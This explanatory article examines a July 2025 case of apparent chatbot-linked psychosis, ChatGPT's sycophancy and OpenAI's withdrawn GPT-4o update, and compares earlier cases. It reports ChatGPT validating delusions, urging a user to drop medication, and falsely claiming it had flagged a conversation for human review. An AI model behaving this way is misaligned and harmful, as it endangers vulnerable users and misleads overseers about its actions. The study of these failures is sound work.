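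Someone could also accept that Lewis was ill, as Spero did, and argue that the illness would have developed anyway and that ChatGPT only shaped the form it took. Delusions have long incorporated the technology of their time. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a gang was tormenting him from a distance with a machine called the air loom. Unlike the air loom, however, ChatGPT could agree with its user. In a post about Lewis that Garbage Day quotes, the psychiatrist Matthew Williams also wrote that paranoia often incorporates contemporary technology, but he added that the trouble with this technology was that it "talks back and may be fueling the paranoia".

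Pressman cited an estimate of 122 million daily ChatGPT users and argued that some of them were bound, by coincidence, to have a first psychotic break around the time they started using it. A rough calculation supports this. If 3% of those users have a psychotic episode at some time in an adult life of sixty years, about 60,000 would have one in any given year, even if chatbots had no effect. A few dozen news stories would be easy to find in a group that size. Pressman also thought the news coverage had "all the hallmarks of a moral panic", because readers love stories about technology corrupting people.

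This is a good reason not to infer a trend from press reports. It is weaker when some of the chatbot's replies are public, because coincidence does not explain why ChatGPT told Lewis that the event was real. Pressman also thought that ChatGPT was far too sycophantic. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, addresses the objection that such people "were about to break anyway". It answers that the objection misses the point, which is that chatbots routinely behave in ways that feed psychotic thinking, even when lasting harm is clearly likely. Even if that criticism is right, it does not show whether Lewis would have posted the same video without a chatbot.

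Lewis may instead have had a sincere grievance that ChatGPT elaborated. Much of the video is about things that do happen to investors, such as stalled deals and gossip, and he may have been right that someone was speaking ill of him. A chatbot that matched his tone could have turned a professional quarrel into a theory with protocols and casualty figures. He might then have believed it, as people believe a confident but mistaken adviser. The claim of twelve deaths is the hardest part to explain this way, because people with business grievances don't normally claim that anyone has died. It would be easier to explain if ChatGPT produced the number first.

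These explanations can overlap, since a person with a real grievance can also fall ill. Dated records would distinguish them better than further study of the posts. Emails or notes from before Lewis discussed the system with ChatGPT would show whether he already believed in it, and how firmly. A complete export of his chats, with the saved memories, would show whether he or the chatbot first mentioned the twelve deaths.

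*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines, with permission, more than a million words of ChatGPT conversations from Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had encouraged to think that the world's fate was in his hands. It reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, which nobody could have learned from a few screenshots.

Even a full transcript would not answer the medical question, which also requires knowing about earlier episodes, sleep, drugs and physical illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference Developed During Intense* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a patient for whom much of this was known. Over eight weeks of heavy ChatGPT use, a student in his twenties developed a severe manic episode in which he believed he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He had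 no personal or family history of mental illness, no history of drug use and no sign of a physical disorder, and he had no symptoms seven months after leaving hospital. The timing could still be a coincidence, because bipolar disorder often begins at about that age, but these facts rule out several obvious alternative explanations that remain possible for Lewis.

In other cases, the cause is unclear even with good records. The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a patient whose clinicians could read her chat logs and see that the chatbot had encouraged her delusions. She recovered in hospital and relapsed three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants, and she was still using chatbots intensively, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. No records this detailed are public about Lewis, and he has no duty to release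 any.

### The Goldwater rule

The American Psychiatric Association's ethical rule about commenting on people in the news goes back to 1964. That year, the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for the office. About 2,400 replied, and nearly half of them said he was not. Some diagnosed him even though they knew him only from the news. Goldwater sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

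The American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater rule in 1973. The rule lets psychiatrists share general knowledge with the public, but makes it unethical for them to give a professional opinion on a public figure whom they have not examined and who has not authorised the statement. In 2017 the association's ethics committee clarified that this covers opinions about a person's behaviour and speech as well as formal diagnoses.

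Defenders of the rule argue that diagnosis from a distance is unreliable, can humiliate the person, and may put others off seeking treatment. Critics reply that psychiatrists sometimes know things the public needs to hear, especially about someone with great power, and that years of public behaviour can be more informative than an interview. The critics' arguments are weaker in Lewis's case because he held no public office and most of the people judging him had only three days of posts to go on.

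The rule binds only the association's members, so it did not restrict Spero, Yudkowsky or Wilkins, or Zakka, who is not a psychiatrist. Williams is a psychiatrist, and he wrote that the case "may be the first high-profile case of psychosis associated with AI". This is a tentative opinion, but it is still about an identifiable man. If Williams belongs to the association and had not examined Lewis, the post would be hard to reconcile with the rule. Garbage Day does not mention whether he is a member.

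Wilkins also quoted Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, in his first report. Pierre had spoken to Futurism earlier about how readily people trust chatbots and how language models tend to say what the user wants to hear. The rule allows general remarks like these, but at the end of an article about Lewis they read like an expert opinion on him, which Pierre had not given.

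Reporters have no such rule, but the reasons behind it apply to them too. They also had good reason to cover the story, since other ChatGPT users might be at risk and Lewis had made his claims in public. Wilkins could have reported that a major OpenAI investor had published ChatGPT's replies as proof of a conspiracy, that the replies looked like fiction, and that several people in the industry were worried about him. That would have given readers the same warning about chatbots without using the word "induced" in the caption.

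## How could ChatGPT have produced those replies?

A language model can produce everything in Lewis's screenshots without access to a secret archive. He asked for a classified report, using words that resemble a well-known body of fiction, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly to please its users. Notes from his earlier chats may also have influenced the replies. How much each of these contributed is uncertain because the full conversations are not public.

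### The prompt, phrase by phrase

The prompt that Wilkins quotes begins "Return the logged containment entry". Programmers say that a database "returns" a record. "The" and "logged" presuppose that the entry exists, much as "When did you stop smoking?" presupposes that the person smoked. The most natural continuation of such an order is a record, whereas "no" would have been an ordinary continuation if Lewis had asked whether ChatGPT had any record of him.

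People use "containment" about oil spills, epidemics and nuclear reactors, but next to "entry" and "classification" it suggests a record from the SCP Foundation, with its "special containment procedures".

Lewis then described the subject of the entry, a "non-institutional semantic actor" whose "recursive outputs" had triggered "model-archived feedback protocols". None of these is an established technical term. "Semantic" means "to do with meaning", so a semantic actor could be anyone who uses words. The terms were so vague that almost any details ChatGPT added would fit. "Model-archived" also implied that the model keeps files on what its users do. OpenAI stores conversations on its servers, but a language model writing a reply cannot look through them for a sealed file, because it has only its context and what it learned in training.

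Lewis asked ChatGPT to "Confirm sealed classification", which left no obvious room for a different answer. ChatGPT replied with nearly the same words, "Sealed Classification Confirmed". A sealed file can also lack details without seeming suspicious, because secrecy explains why nobody else has seen it and why black bars cover parts of it.

The last instruction, "exclude interpretive pathology", probably mattered most. If Lewis meant that the reply should not treat his ideas as symptoms, he had ruled out what a worried friend would have said. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and a reply that expressed concern about him would have broken this one. He may have thought he was asking for undistorted facts rather than trying to silence a warning, because in his theory the system made its targets look unstable.

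The wording made a fictional report likely, but OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to say that it had no such archive. Tangermann describes an experiment by David RSD in which ChatGPT came close to that answer until he gave it Lewis's posts and one of Lewis's prompts.

### Jeremy Howard's explanation

Howard thought that Lewis had "happened across" words in the style of the SCP site, and that these led ChatGPT to draw on the site's 30 million or more words. He described a "self-reinforcing feedback loop" in which ChatGPT's replies then influenced Lewis, because the stories are meant to be compelling.

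Language models learn by predicting the next token, and to do that for an SCP report, a model has to pick up the order of the report's parts. Know Your Meme reproduces a sample, SCP-079, in which an AI on a 1978 home computer has become hostile and tried to escape. The report has a clearance level, an item number, an object class, containment procedures and a description. ChatGPT gave Lewis an access level, an entry number, an actor type, containment measures and an incident summary. The sample also shows that SCP writers were already putting AI programs into containment reports, so a prompt that mentioned both a "model" and "containment" had a precedent.

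The site's size explains less than Howard implied. Companies train large models on trillions of words, so the site's 30 million might be only a few in every million. Its distinctiveness probably matters more, because few other texts combine containment, sealed files and paranormal "entities". A handful of such words is therefore enough to identify the genre.

Sam Hughes, a prominent SCP author who writes as qntm, did not find ChatGPT's version a very good imitation. A commenter on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* quotes him as saying that the name "Mirrorthread" was "just too much", because "mirror" and "thread" suggest so many unrelated things that together they mean nothing. He compared this kind of language to a spice that cannot make up the whole dish, and ChatGPT's replies to Lewis contained a great deal of it.

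Howard had only the published screenshots, and OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's training data, so he could only infer where the replies came from, not trace any of them to a particular story. His claim that the style of a prompt affects the style of a reply is well supported, since both David RSD and Futurism's journalists got similar reports using Lewis's vocabulary. His claim that the replies changed Lewis is harder to check. If Lewis's early prompts were in plain English and the later ones were full of terms like "protocol" and "actor", Howard would probably be right. If Lewis used the jargon from the first day, he influenced ChatGPT more than it influenced him.

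ChatGPT's own earlier replies could also have kept the fiction going, since each new reply tends to be consistent with what is already in the context. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined the chats of 19 other users and found that this tendency was the strongest influence measured.

### Memory and the "root of the model"

ChatGPT's memory feature could have carried the fiction from one chat to the next. Suppose ChatGPT invents the name "Mirrorthread" in one conversation, and the software saves a note that this is the user's designation. If ChatGPT then uses the name weeks later, in a new chat about a stalled business deal, it would seem to have recognised the user on its own. Something like this might explain why Lewis thought GPT had "independently" found his pattern.

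A saved note can also leave out its context. If a name came up while a user and a chatbot were playing a game, and the note records only the name, the chatbot may later treat it as a fact about the user.

In *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, which he dated 21 July 2025, Pressman gave memory as one reason so many of the reported cases involved ChatGPT rather than its competitors. He argued that with memory on, a user can no longer escape a strange conversation by starting another, and the same frame can persist across unrelated topics. He suggested turning memory off in a random share of conversations so that users would occasionally get a different perspective.

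OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

Memory does not alter the model, so ChatGPT could not have "sealed" anything at its "root". The programmer Simon Willison described a language model as "basically just a big file" full of numbers in *Talking Large Language Models with Rooftop Ruby*. A conversation uses those numbers without changing them. To change them, OpenAI has to train the model further, test the result and release a new version. It made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

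OpenAI uses some customers' conversations in training, depending on their settings, so Lewis's chats could conceivably have slightly affected a later version of the model. But OpenAI's staff would have made that change in a separate training process that also used a vast amount of other material. If a model had learned the pattern from Lewis's chats, its output would repeat what he said without confirming it.

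Matching answers from the same version of ChatGPT don't independently confirm each other, because everyone who uses that version is using the same file of numbers. Lewis invited others to try similar prompts, and he may have expected matching answers to count as independent confirmation. One commenter on Pressman's essay thought that people who see the same themes in different accounts conclude that something real is embedded in the model. The model does have a habit of writing about those themes, but it is an unreliable source, and repeating them to more people adds no evidence that they are true.

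Pressman also thought that many users cannot tell ChatGPT's real features from text that imitates them. A model with no search tool may write that it is searching the web and then invent an article. Someone he spoke to on the social network Bluesky believed that OpenAI had removed an official ChatGPT feature that rated the model's confidence in each claim. Pressman thought the model had probably made the ratings up. The "Access Level" line in Lewis's screenshot could mislead in the same way, because it looks like output from a system that checks permissions.

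Pressman disagreed with the philosopher Krista Thomason, who had compared ChatGPT in *Psychology Today* to a fortune teller whose vague statements let clients fill in the gaps. He thought a better comparison was a psychic who keeps secret notes on each client and uses them to sound well informed. The screenshots fit both comparisons to some extent. ChatGPT supplied precise-looking numbers and a name, but the phrase "unbound linguistic process" is vague enough for readers to supply their own meaning.

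### Which model did Lewis use?

ChatGPT's default model in July 2025 was GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it the following month, Willison (2025) wrote that it had been the default for most users.

The screenshot that names GPT-4o is weak evidence that Lewis was using it. Language models often misstate their own version, and Lewis may have typed the name earlier in the chat. Paying customers could also choose other models. GPT-4o is the best guess, but neither Lewis nor OpenAI has confirmed it.

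### How training on approval produces flattery

To train a chat model, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text, then trains it on examples of good replies written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

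The weights given to these signals can determine what the model learns. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for popularity, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.84 to 0.58. If accuracy counts for only 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.52. Over many comparisons like the second, the model becomes more likely to flatter users, even though nobody has told it to.

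Pressman called this a structural problem with training on human feedback. People mostly rate what they can judge immediately, so advice that feels good today but damages a friendship next month gets no penalty. Users who have solved their problem seldom come back to report how it went. He suggested that ChatGPT ask people about a conversation again days or months later. One user he interviewed had come close to psychosis after ChatGPT kept encouraging them beyond what they understood. Telling ChatGPT to stop validating everything had not helped.

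### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's messages. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged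 impulsive actions.

OpenAI's required checks for new versions did not include a test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The New York Times gave a more critical account in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that staff called the update HH, and that it beat other candidates partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

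The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Staff may have discussed the problem without recording a formal objection, but "slightly off" then seems a mild summary of what they were saying.

OpenAI said that the restored version was "more balanced", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and first released in late March, was itself sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to restore an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which also suggests that the sycophancy started before HH.

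HH was in general use for only about four days, nearly three months before Lewis posted the screenshots. It could have influenced a few of his earlier conversations, and perhaps some saved notes, but not the July replies directly. GG is a more plausible source, if he was using the default and OpenAI had not changed it much in the meantime.

OpenAI missed other chances to notice the problem. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The company's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Some of its safety researchers had suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea was set aside for months, partly because some colleagues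 thought the study behind it was too small.

A company that selects versions of a chatbot partly by how often people come back will tend to select agreeable ones. None of this proves that OpenAI wanted users to lose touch with reality. Much of its interest in return visits was ordinary for a business, and people also return to products because they are useful.

### How agreement can pass for evidence

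A user can become convinced through small steps that each seem reasonable. Suppose someone gives a suspicion a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. She describes it to a chatbot, the chatbot agrees, and she decides that agreement from a knowledgeable source should double the odds. After five of these exchanges, she thinks the suspicion is more likely true than false.

| Agreements so far | Odds | Chance that the suspicion is true |
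|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | 63% |

Her arithmetic is right, but she should not have doubled the odds. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, she should multiply them by the chance of hearing agreement if the suspicion is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the suspicion is false. Doubling would make sense for an adviser who agrees with 80% of true suspicions and 40% of false ones. For a chatbot that always agrees, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 19 however often she asks. If the chatbot agrees with 98% of true suspicions and 95% of false ones, five agreements should raise her estimate only from 5% to about 6%.

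She also treats the five replies as separate pieces of evidence. If the chatbot has the earlier conversation in its context, the later replies partly repeat the first, so five replies from even a fairly honest chatbot would justify less than five doublings.

### Formal models of the loop

Researchers published several mathematical versions of this loop in 2026. One of them, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describes a chatbot that picks examples the user would expect to see if her hypothesis were true. Her only mistake is to treat these examples as a fair sample of the world. When she updates on them by Bayes' rule, she becomes more confident, even if she is unbiased and doesn't want the hypothesis to be true.

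*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed simulation. The simulated user considers two opposing statements, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% chance of being true. In each round she expresses an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current beliefs. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way, and reports one. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

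An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just expressed, and makes it up if necessary. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident in the false statement. Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she reaches 99% once she has heard twelve more reports for the false statement than against it.

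This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, because whichever opinion the user favoured early on grew stronger. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies raised the rate significantly. The researchers also tried a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every setting above zero, so in the simulation agreeing with the user did harm beyond that caused by false statements.

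They then tested two possible remedies. The first, forbidding the chatbot to make anything up, made spirals less common but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true items to report. With two items to choose from, at least one is misleading 64% of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would report a misleading item only 40% of the time. The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She then tried to work out how often it was, as well as which statement was true. This made spirals much less common. When the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of replies, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, but at higher rates the user more easily noticed the sycophancy.

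Combining the remedies did not eliminate the problem either. A chatbot that selected true facts misled the warned user more than a chatbot that invented facts did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

The title is a little stronger than the result. The unwarned user reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and most of the dramatic numbers depend on that assumption. For the warned user, probability theory limits the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false statement to about 1%, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reasonably reply that small rates matter when a product has a billion users. A warning may also help a real person much less than it helps a perfect reasoner, especially if that person enjoys being agreed with.

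*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticizes earlier models because their user has no friends, newspapers or other sources to consult, and it adds outside social influence. It also describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy and the user's satisfaction increase each other, which speeds up the spiral.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) treats belief like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one of which represents delusion. Weak flattery leaves the ball roughly where it was. When flattery passes a critical level, the chatbot's feedback strengthens whatever leaning the user began with, and random events can then push the ball from one valley into the other. If people behave like this, someone could use a flattering chatbot for a long time without trouble and then change quite suddenly.

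These models show that a loop of agreement can mislead someone who is not ill or especially gullible. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers chose the numbers. The models also leave out much of what matters in a real case, such as sleep, fear and the pleasure of being understood, and a simulated user who is 99% sure of something false is not psychotic. Lewis's case also differs from the simulations because, by his own account, he believed in the system before ChatGPT confirmed it.

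### What OpenAI has changed, and what tests show

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. That month, Psychiatric Times (2025) welcomed the company's admission that ChatGPT had been "too agreeable" and had failed to recognise signs of delusion. In October, OpenAI released another update, meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress and calm conversations. ChatGPT also began to encourage breaks during long sessions.

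Many users disliked the change and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for those who wanted it and later let people choose a friendlier personality. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the goals included raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. About 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people.

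Tests from 2026 suggest that the newer models are much better. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives chatbots higher scores the more often they show behaviours linked to delusions.

| Model | Endorses delusion | Misrepresents its abilities | Misrepresents its sentience | Metaphysical themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 26.6 | 18.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 80.8 |
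| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 41.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 21.1 | 32.6 | 53.8 |

GPT-4o scored about twice as high as the older GPT-4 Turbo for endorsing delusions, so OpenAI's models got worse on this measure before they improved. The score for misrepresenting abilities is also relevant to Lewis, since a chatbot that says it has looked up a sealed file is claiming an ability it lacks. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, shows that different companies' models have not improved equally.

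A single score can hide how a chatbot's replies change over a long conversation. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants read long test conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. One wrote that GPT-4o had "completely spiraled" into reinforcing delusions within about ten turns. Another noted that GPT-5 mostly reinforced the delusion in the first few turns and later redirected the user and suggested help. A Stanford team had found roughly the opposite weakness in October 2025, when GPT-5 gave good individual answers but missed harmful patterns over many exchanges. The tests used different conversations, and OpenAI had revised its safeguards in between.

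The research assistants compared ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface with the API, which programmers use to connect to a model. The same model can behave differently in the two because OpenAI may add different instructions and filters. OpenAI had also said it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without the user choosing to switch. Tests through the API may therefore not reflect what ordinary users see.

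*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares conversations in which a user becomes increasingly distressed, with and without delusional ideas. Commercial models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened earlier when the user was delusional, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was also more dismissive. Two smaller models that anyone can download, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost never intervened when delusions were present, and OpenAI's improvements don't help people who use models like these.

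Sycophancy also persists in ordinary use. In May 2026, Willison quoted an Anthropic study of people who had asked Claude for personal guidance. The study found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

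## How does the episode compare with earlier cases?

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues found detailed news accounts, published between April and June 2025, of 17 people with chatbot-linked psychosis (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Lewis posted his video a few weeks later. His posts use language similar to that in the earlier cases and show a similar trust in ChatGPT's replies. But he said his belief came first, which is unusual among these cases, and outsiders know much less about him than about the people in the best-documented ones.

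### The Rolling Stone cases

Miles Klee's May 2025 *Rolling Stone* article relied mainly on accounts from people whose partners had changed. One was a 41-year-old nonprofit worker he called Kat, whose story he retold in KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*. Kat and her second husband had agreed to base their marriage on facts and reason. Her husband started using a chatbot around 2023, at first to write messages to her and then for philosophical questions. Within weeks, Klee said, she hardly recognised him. At their last meeting he made her turn off her phone because he feared spies, and said he had access to "secrets so mind-blowing she wouldn't even believe them".

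Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* summarised several of Klee's other cases. One woman's partner said ChatGPT had given him blueprints for a teleporter. A man said his wife was remaking her life as a spiritual adviser with the help of "ChatGPT Jesus". Another man, who had a history of mental health problems, had used ChatGPT for coding until the conversations turned mystical, and he wondered whether he was delusional. Tangermann also wrote that ChatGPT had called Kat's husband a "spiral starchild", but in Klee's article the chatbot used that name for the partner of a different woman, a teacher.

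Partners are good witnesses to a change in someone's behaviour, but they may not know what the person was thinking before the change became visible. Kat's husband did not give his own account. His case also began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so that model's sycophancy cannot explain how it started.

### The New York Times cases

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, was the main subject of a *New York Times* article in June 2025. He had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions before asking it in May about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", or "souls seeded into false systems to wake them from within", according to *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025). It also encouraged him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and cut off his family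 and friends, and he did. When he asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely, ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall.

Torres and his mother told the *Times* that he had no history of an illness that might cause a break with reality. Ketamine, withdrawal from medication and lack of sleep could have made his condition worse, though ChatGPT had recommended at least some of them. Accounts differ on how the episode ended. The article *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* says the delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions. But eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* says he came to believe he was responsible for protecting ChatGPT's "morality", which sounds more like a new belief than a recovery.

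The *Times* also described Allyson, a mother of two who started using ChatGPT to explore what she called spiritual intuition. She became convinced that it was putting her in touch with Kael, a non-physical being whom she considered her true partner. eWeek reports that this led to a violent fight with her husband and that the couple were divorcing.

Alex Taylor's case was the most serious. Taylor, a 35-year-old man in Florida, believed that he had made contact with a conscious being inside OpenAI's software, whom he called Juliet. He later came to believe that the company had killed her. On 25 April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he planned violence and meant to provoke the police into shooting him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage him and only later urged him to seek help. After an altercation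 that day, Taylor's father called the police, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

The public evidence for this case is unusually good. WPTV's *Father of man killed in Port St. Lucie officer-involved shooting*, a local report from the following Monday, includes police body-camera video. At that point Kent Taylor, the father, was questioning the department's procedures and training. He later told WPTV that the chatbot may have led to his son's death, and showed its reporter notebooks with hundreds of messages between his son and the chatbot. He said his son had been using AI to write a novel about corporations that had taken over the world through AI. The son's delusion about OpenAI resembles that plot, so he may not have kept the novel separate from what he believed.

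Taylor was already seriously ill, although the reports disagree about his diagnoses. Al-Sibai lists bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, while Nolan, citing *Rolling Stone*, lists bipolar disorder, schizoaffective disorder and Asperger's syndrome. Al-Sibai also reports that Taylor had previously used ChatGPT without trouble. ChatGPT did not cause his illness in the strict sense, but it may have triggered or worsened the final episode.

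### Futurism's commitments and arrest

Futurism published two long reports in June 2025. The first, *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions*, includes the exchange closest to Lewis's in subject. ChatGPT told a man that it had detected evidence the FBI was targeting him, and that he could read redacted CIA files with his mind.

The second report, Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025), includes interviews with relatives, friends and one man who had recovered enough to tell his own story. The man was in his early forties, had just started a stressful job, and wanted ChatGPT's help with administrative work. Within ten days he believed the world was in danger and he had to save it. He remembered trying to speak "backwards through time" to a police officer. During a moment of clarity he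 agreed to go to hospital.

About twelve weeks earlier, another man had asked ChatGPT for help with a gardening and construction project. His wife said he came to believe that he had created a sentient AI and "broken" mathematics and physics. He stopped sleeping, lost weight and lost his job. Doctors committed him to a psychiatric facility against his will after his wife found him in immediate danger of suicide. The people Futurism interviewed said neither man had a history of such illness.

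Two people in the news report had managed a mental illness with medication for years. A woman with bipolar disorder started an e-book with ChatGPT's help, stopped taking her medication and began to call herself a prophet. A man with schizophrenia formed a romantic relationship with Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's technology. He stopped taking his medication too, and the chatbot agreed to stay up late with him. Police arrested him in early June for a non-violent offence, and he spent a few weeks in jail before moving to a mental health facility. He is the only person in the report who went to jail, although the headline might suggest several.

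Joseph Pierre, the psychiatrist Wilkins later quoted in his report on Lewis, reviewed details of these cases and some of the conversations. He agreed that the people appeared to have a form of delusional psychosis and emphasised "the delusional part". This was an informed impression based on material reporters gave him, and it could not replace an examination.

### Allan Brooks and a million words of transcript

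The best-documented comparable case is that of Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Ontario. His episode took place in May 2025, before Lewis's posts. It became public only in August, when the *Times* reported it, so Spero and Wilkins could not have had it in mind in July.

Brooks had been asking ChatGPT everyday questions for a couple of years, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). In May, a conversation about mathematics led him to believe that he had found a formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Nolan puts the conversation at more than 300 hours over about three weeks, roughly fourteen hours a day. ChatGPT urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam. The *Times* found that he asked for some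 kind of reality check more than fifty times, and that ChatGPT reassured him.

A different chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks escape the delusion, probably because its context did not include three weeks of agreeing with him. ChatGPT's first answer to David RSD, before he gave it Lewis's posts, was sensible, perhaps for the same reason.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript from Brooks. He then applied OpenAI and MIT Media Lab classifiers, which automatically label messages for particular features. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to the TechCrunch article *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

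These figures describe ChatGPT's behaviour, not Brooks's health, and they come from one conversation that Adler chose because it had gone badly wrong. They would be more informative if compared with the same scores for ordinary long chats. But they are similar to what a Stanford team found in the logs of 19 other users who reported harm, where more than 80% of the chatbot's messages showed signs of sycophancy. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* says that some of those users lost relationships or careers, and that one died by suicide.

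Near the end of the transcript, Adler found that Brooks, once he realised what had happened, told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally", and hours later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the case was marked for human review. It had done none of this and had no means of doing it. People can evidently believe such claims without being ill. Nolan reports that ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler, after four years at OpenAI, wondered whether he was mistaken and asked the company, which confirmed that the feature did not exist.

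Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself and described severe psychological harm. They told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, and after he complained, they sent general advice about hallucinations. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

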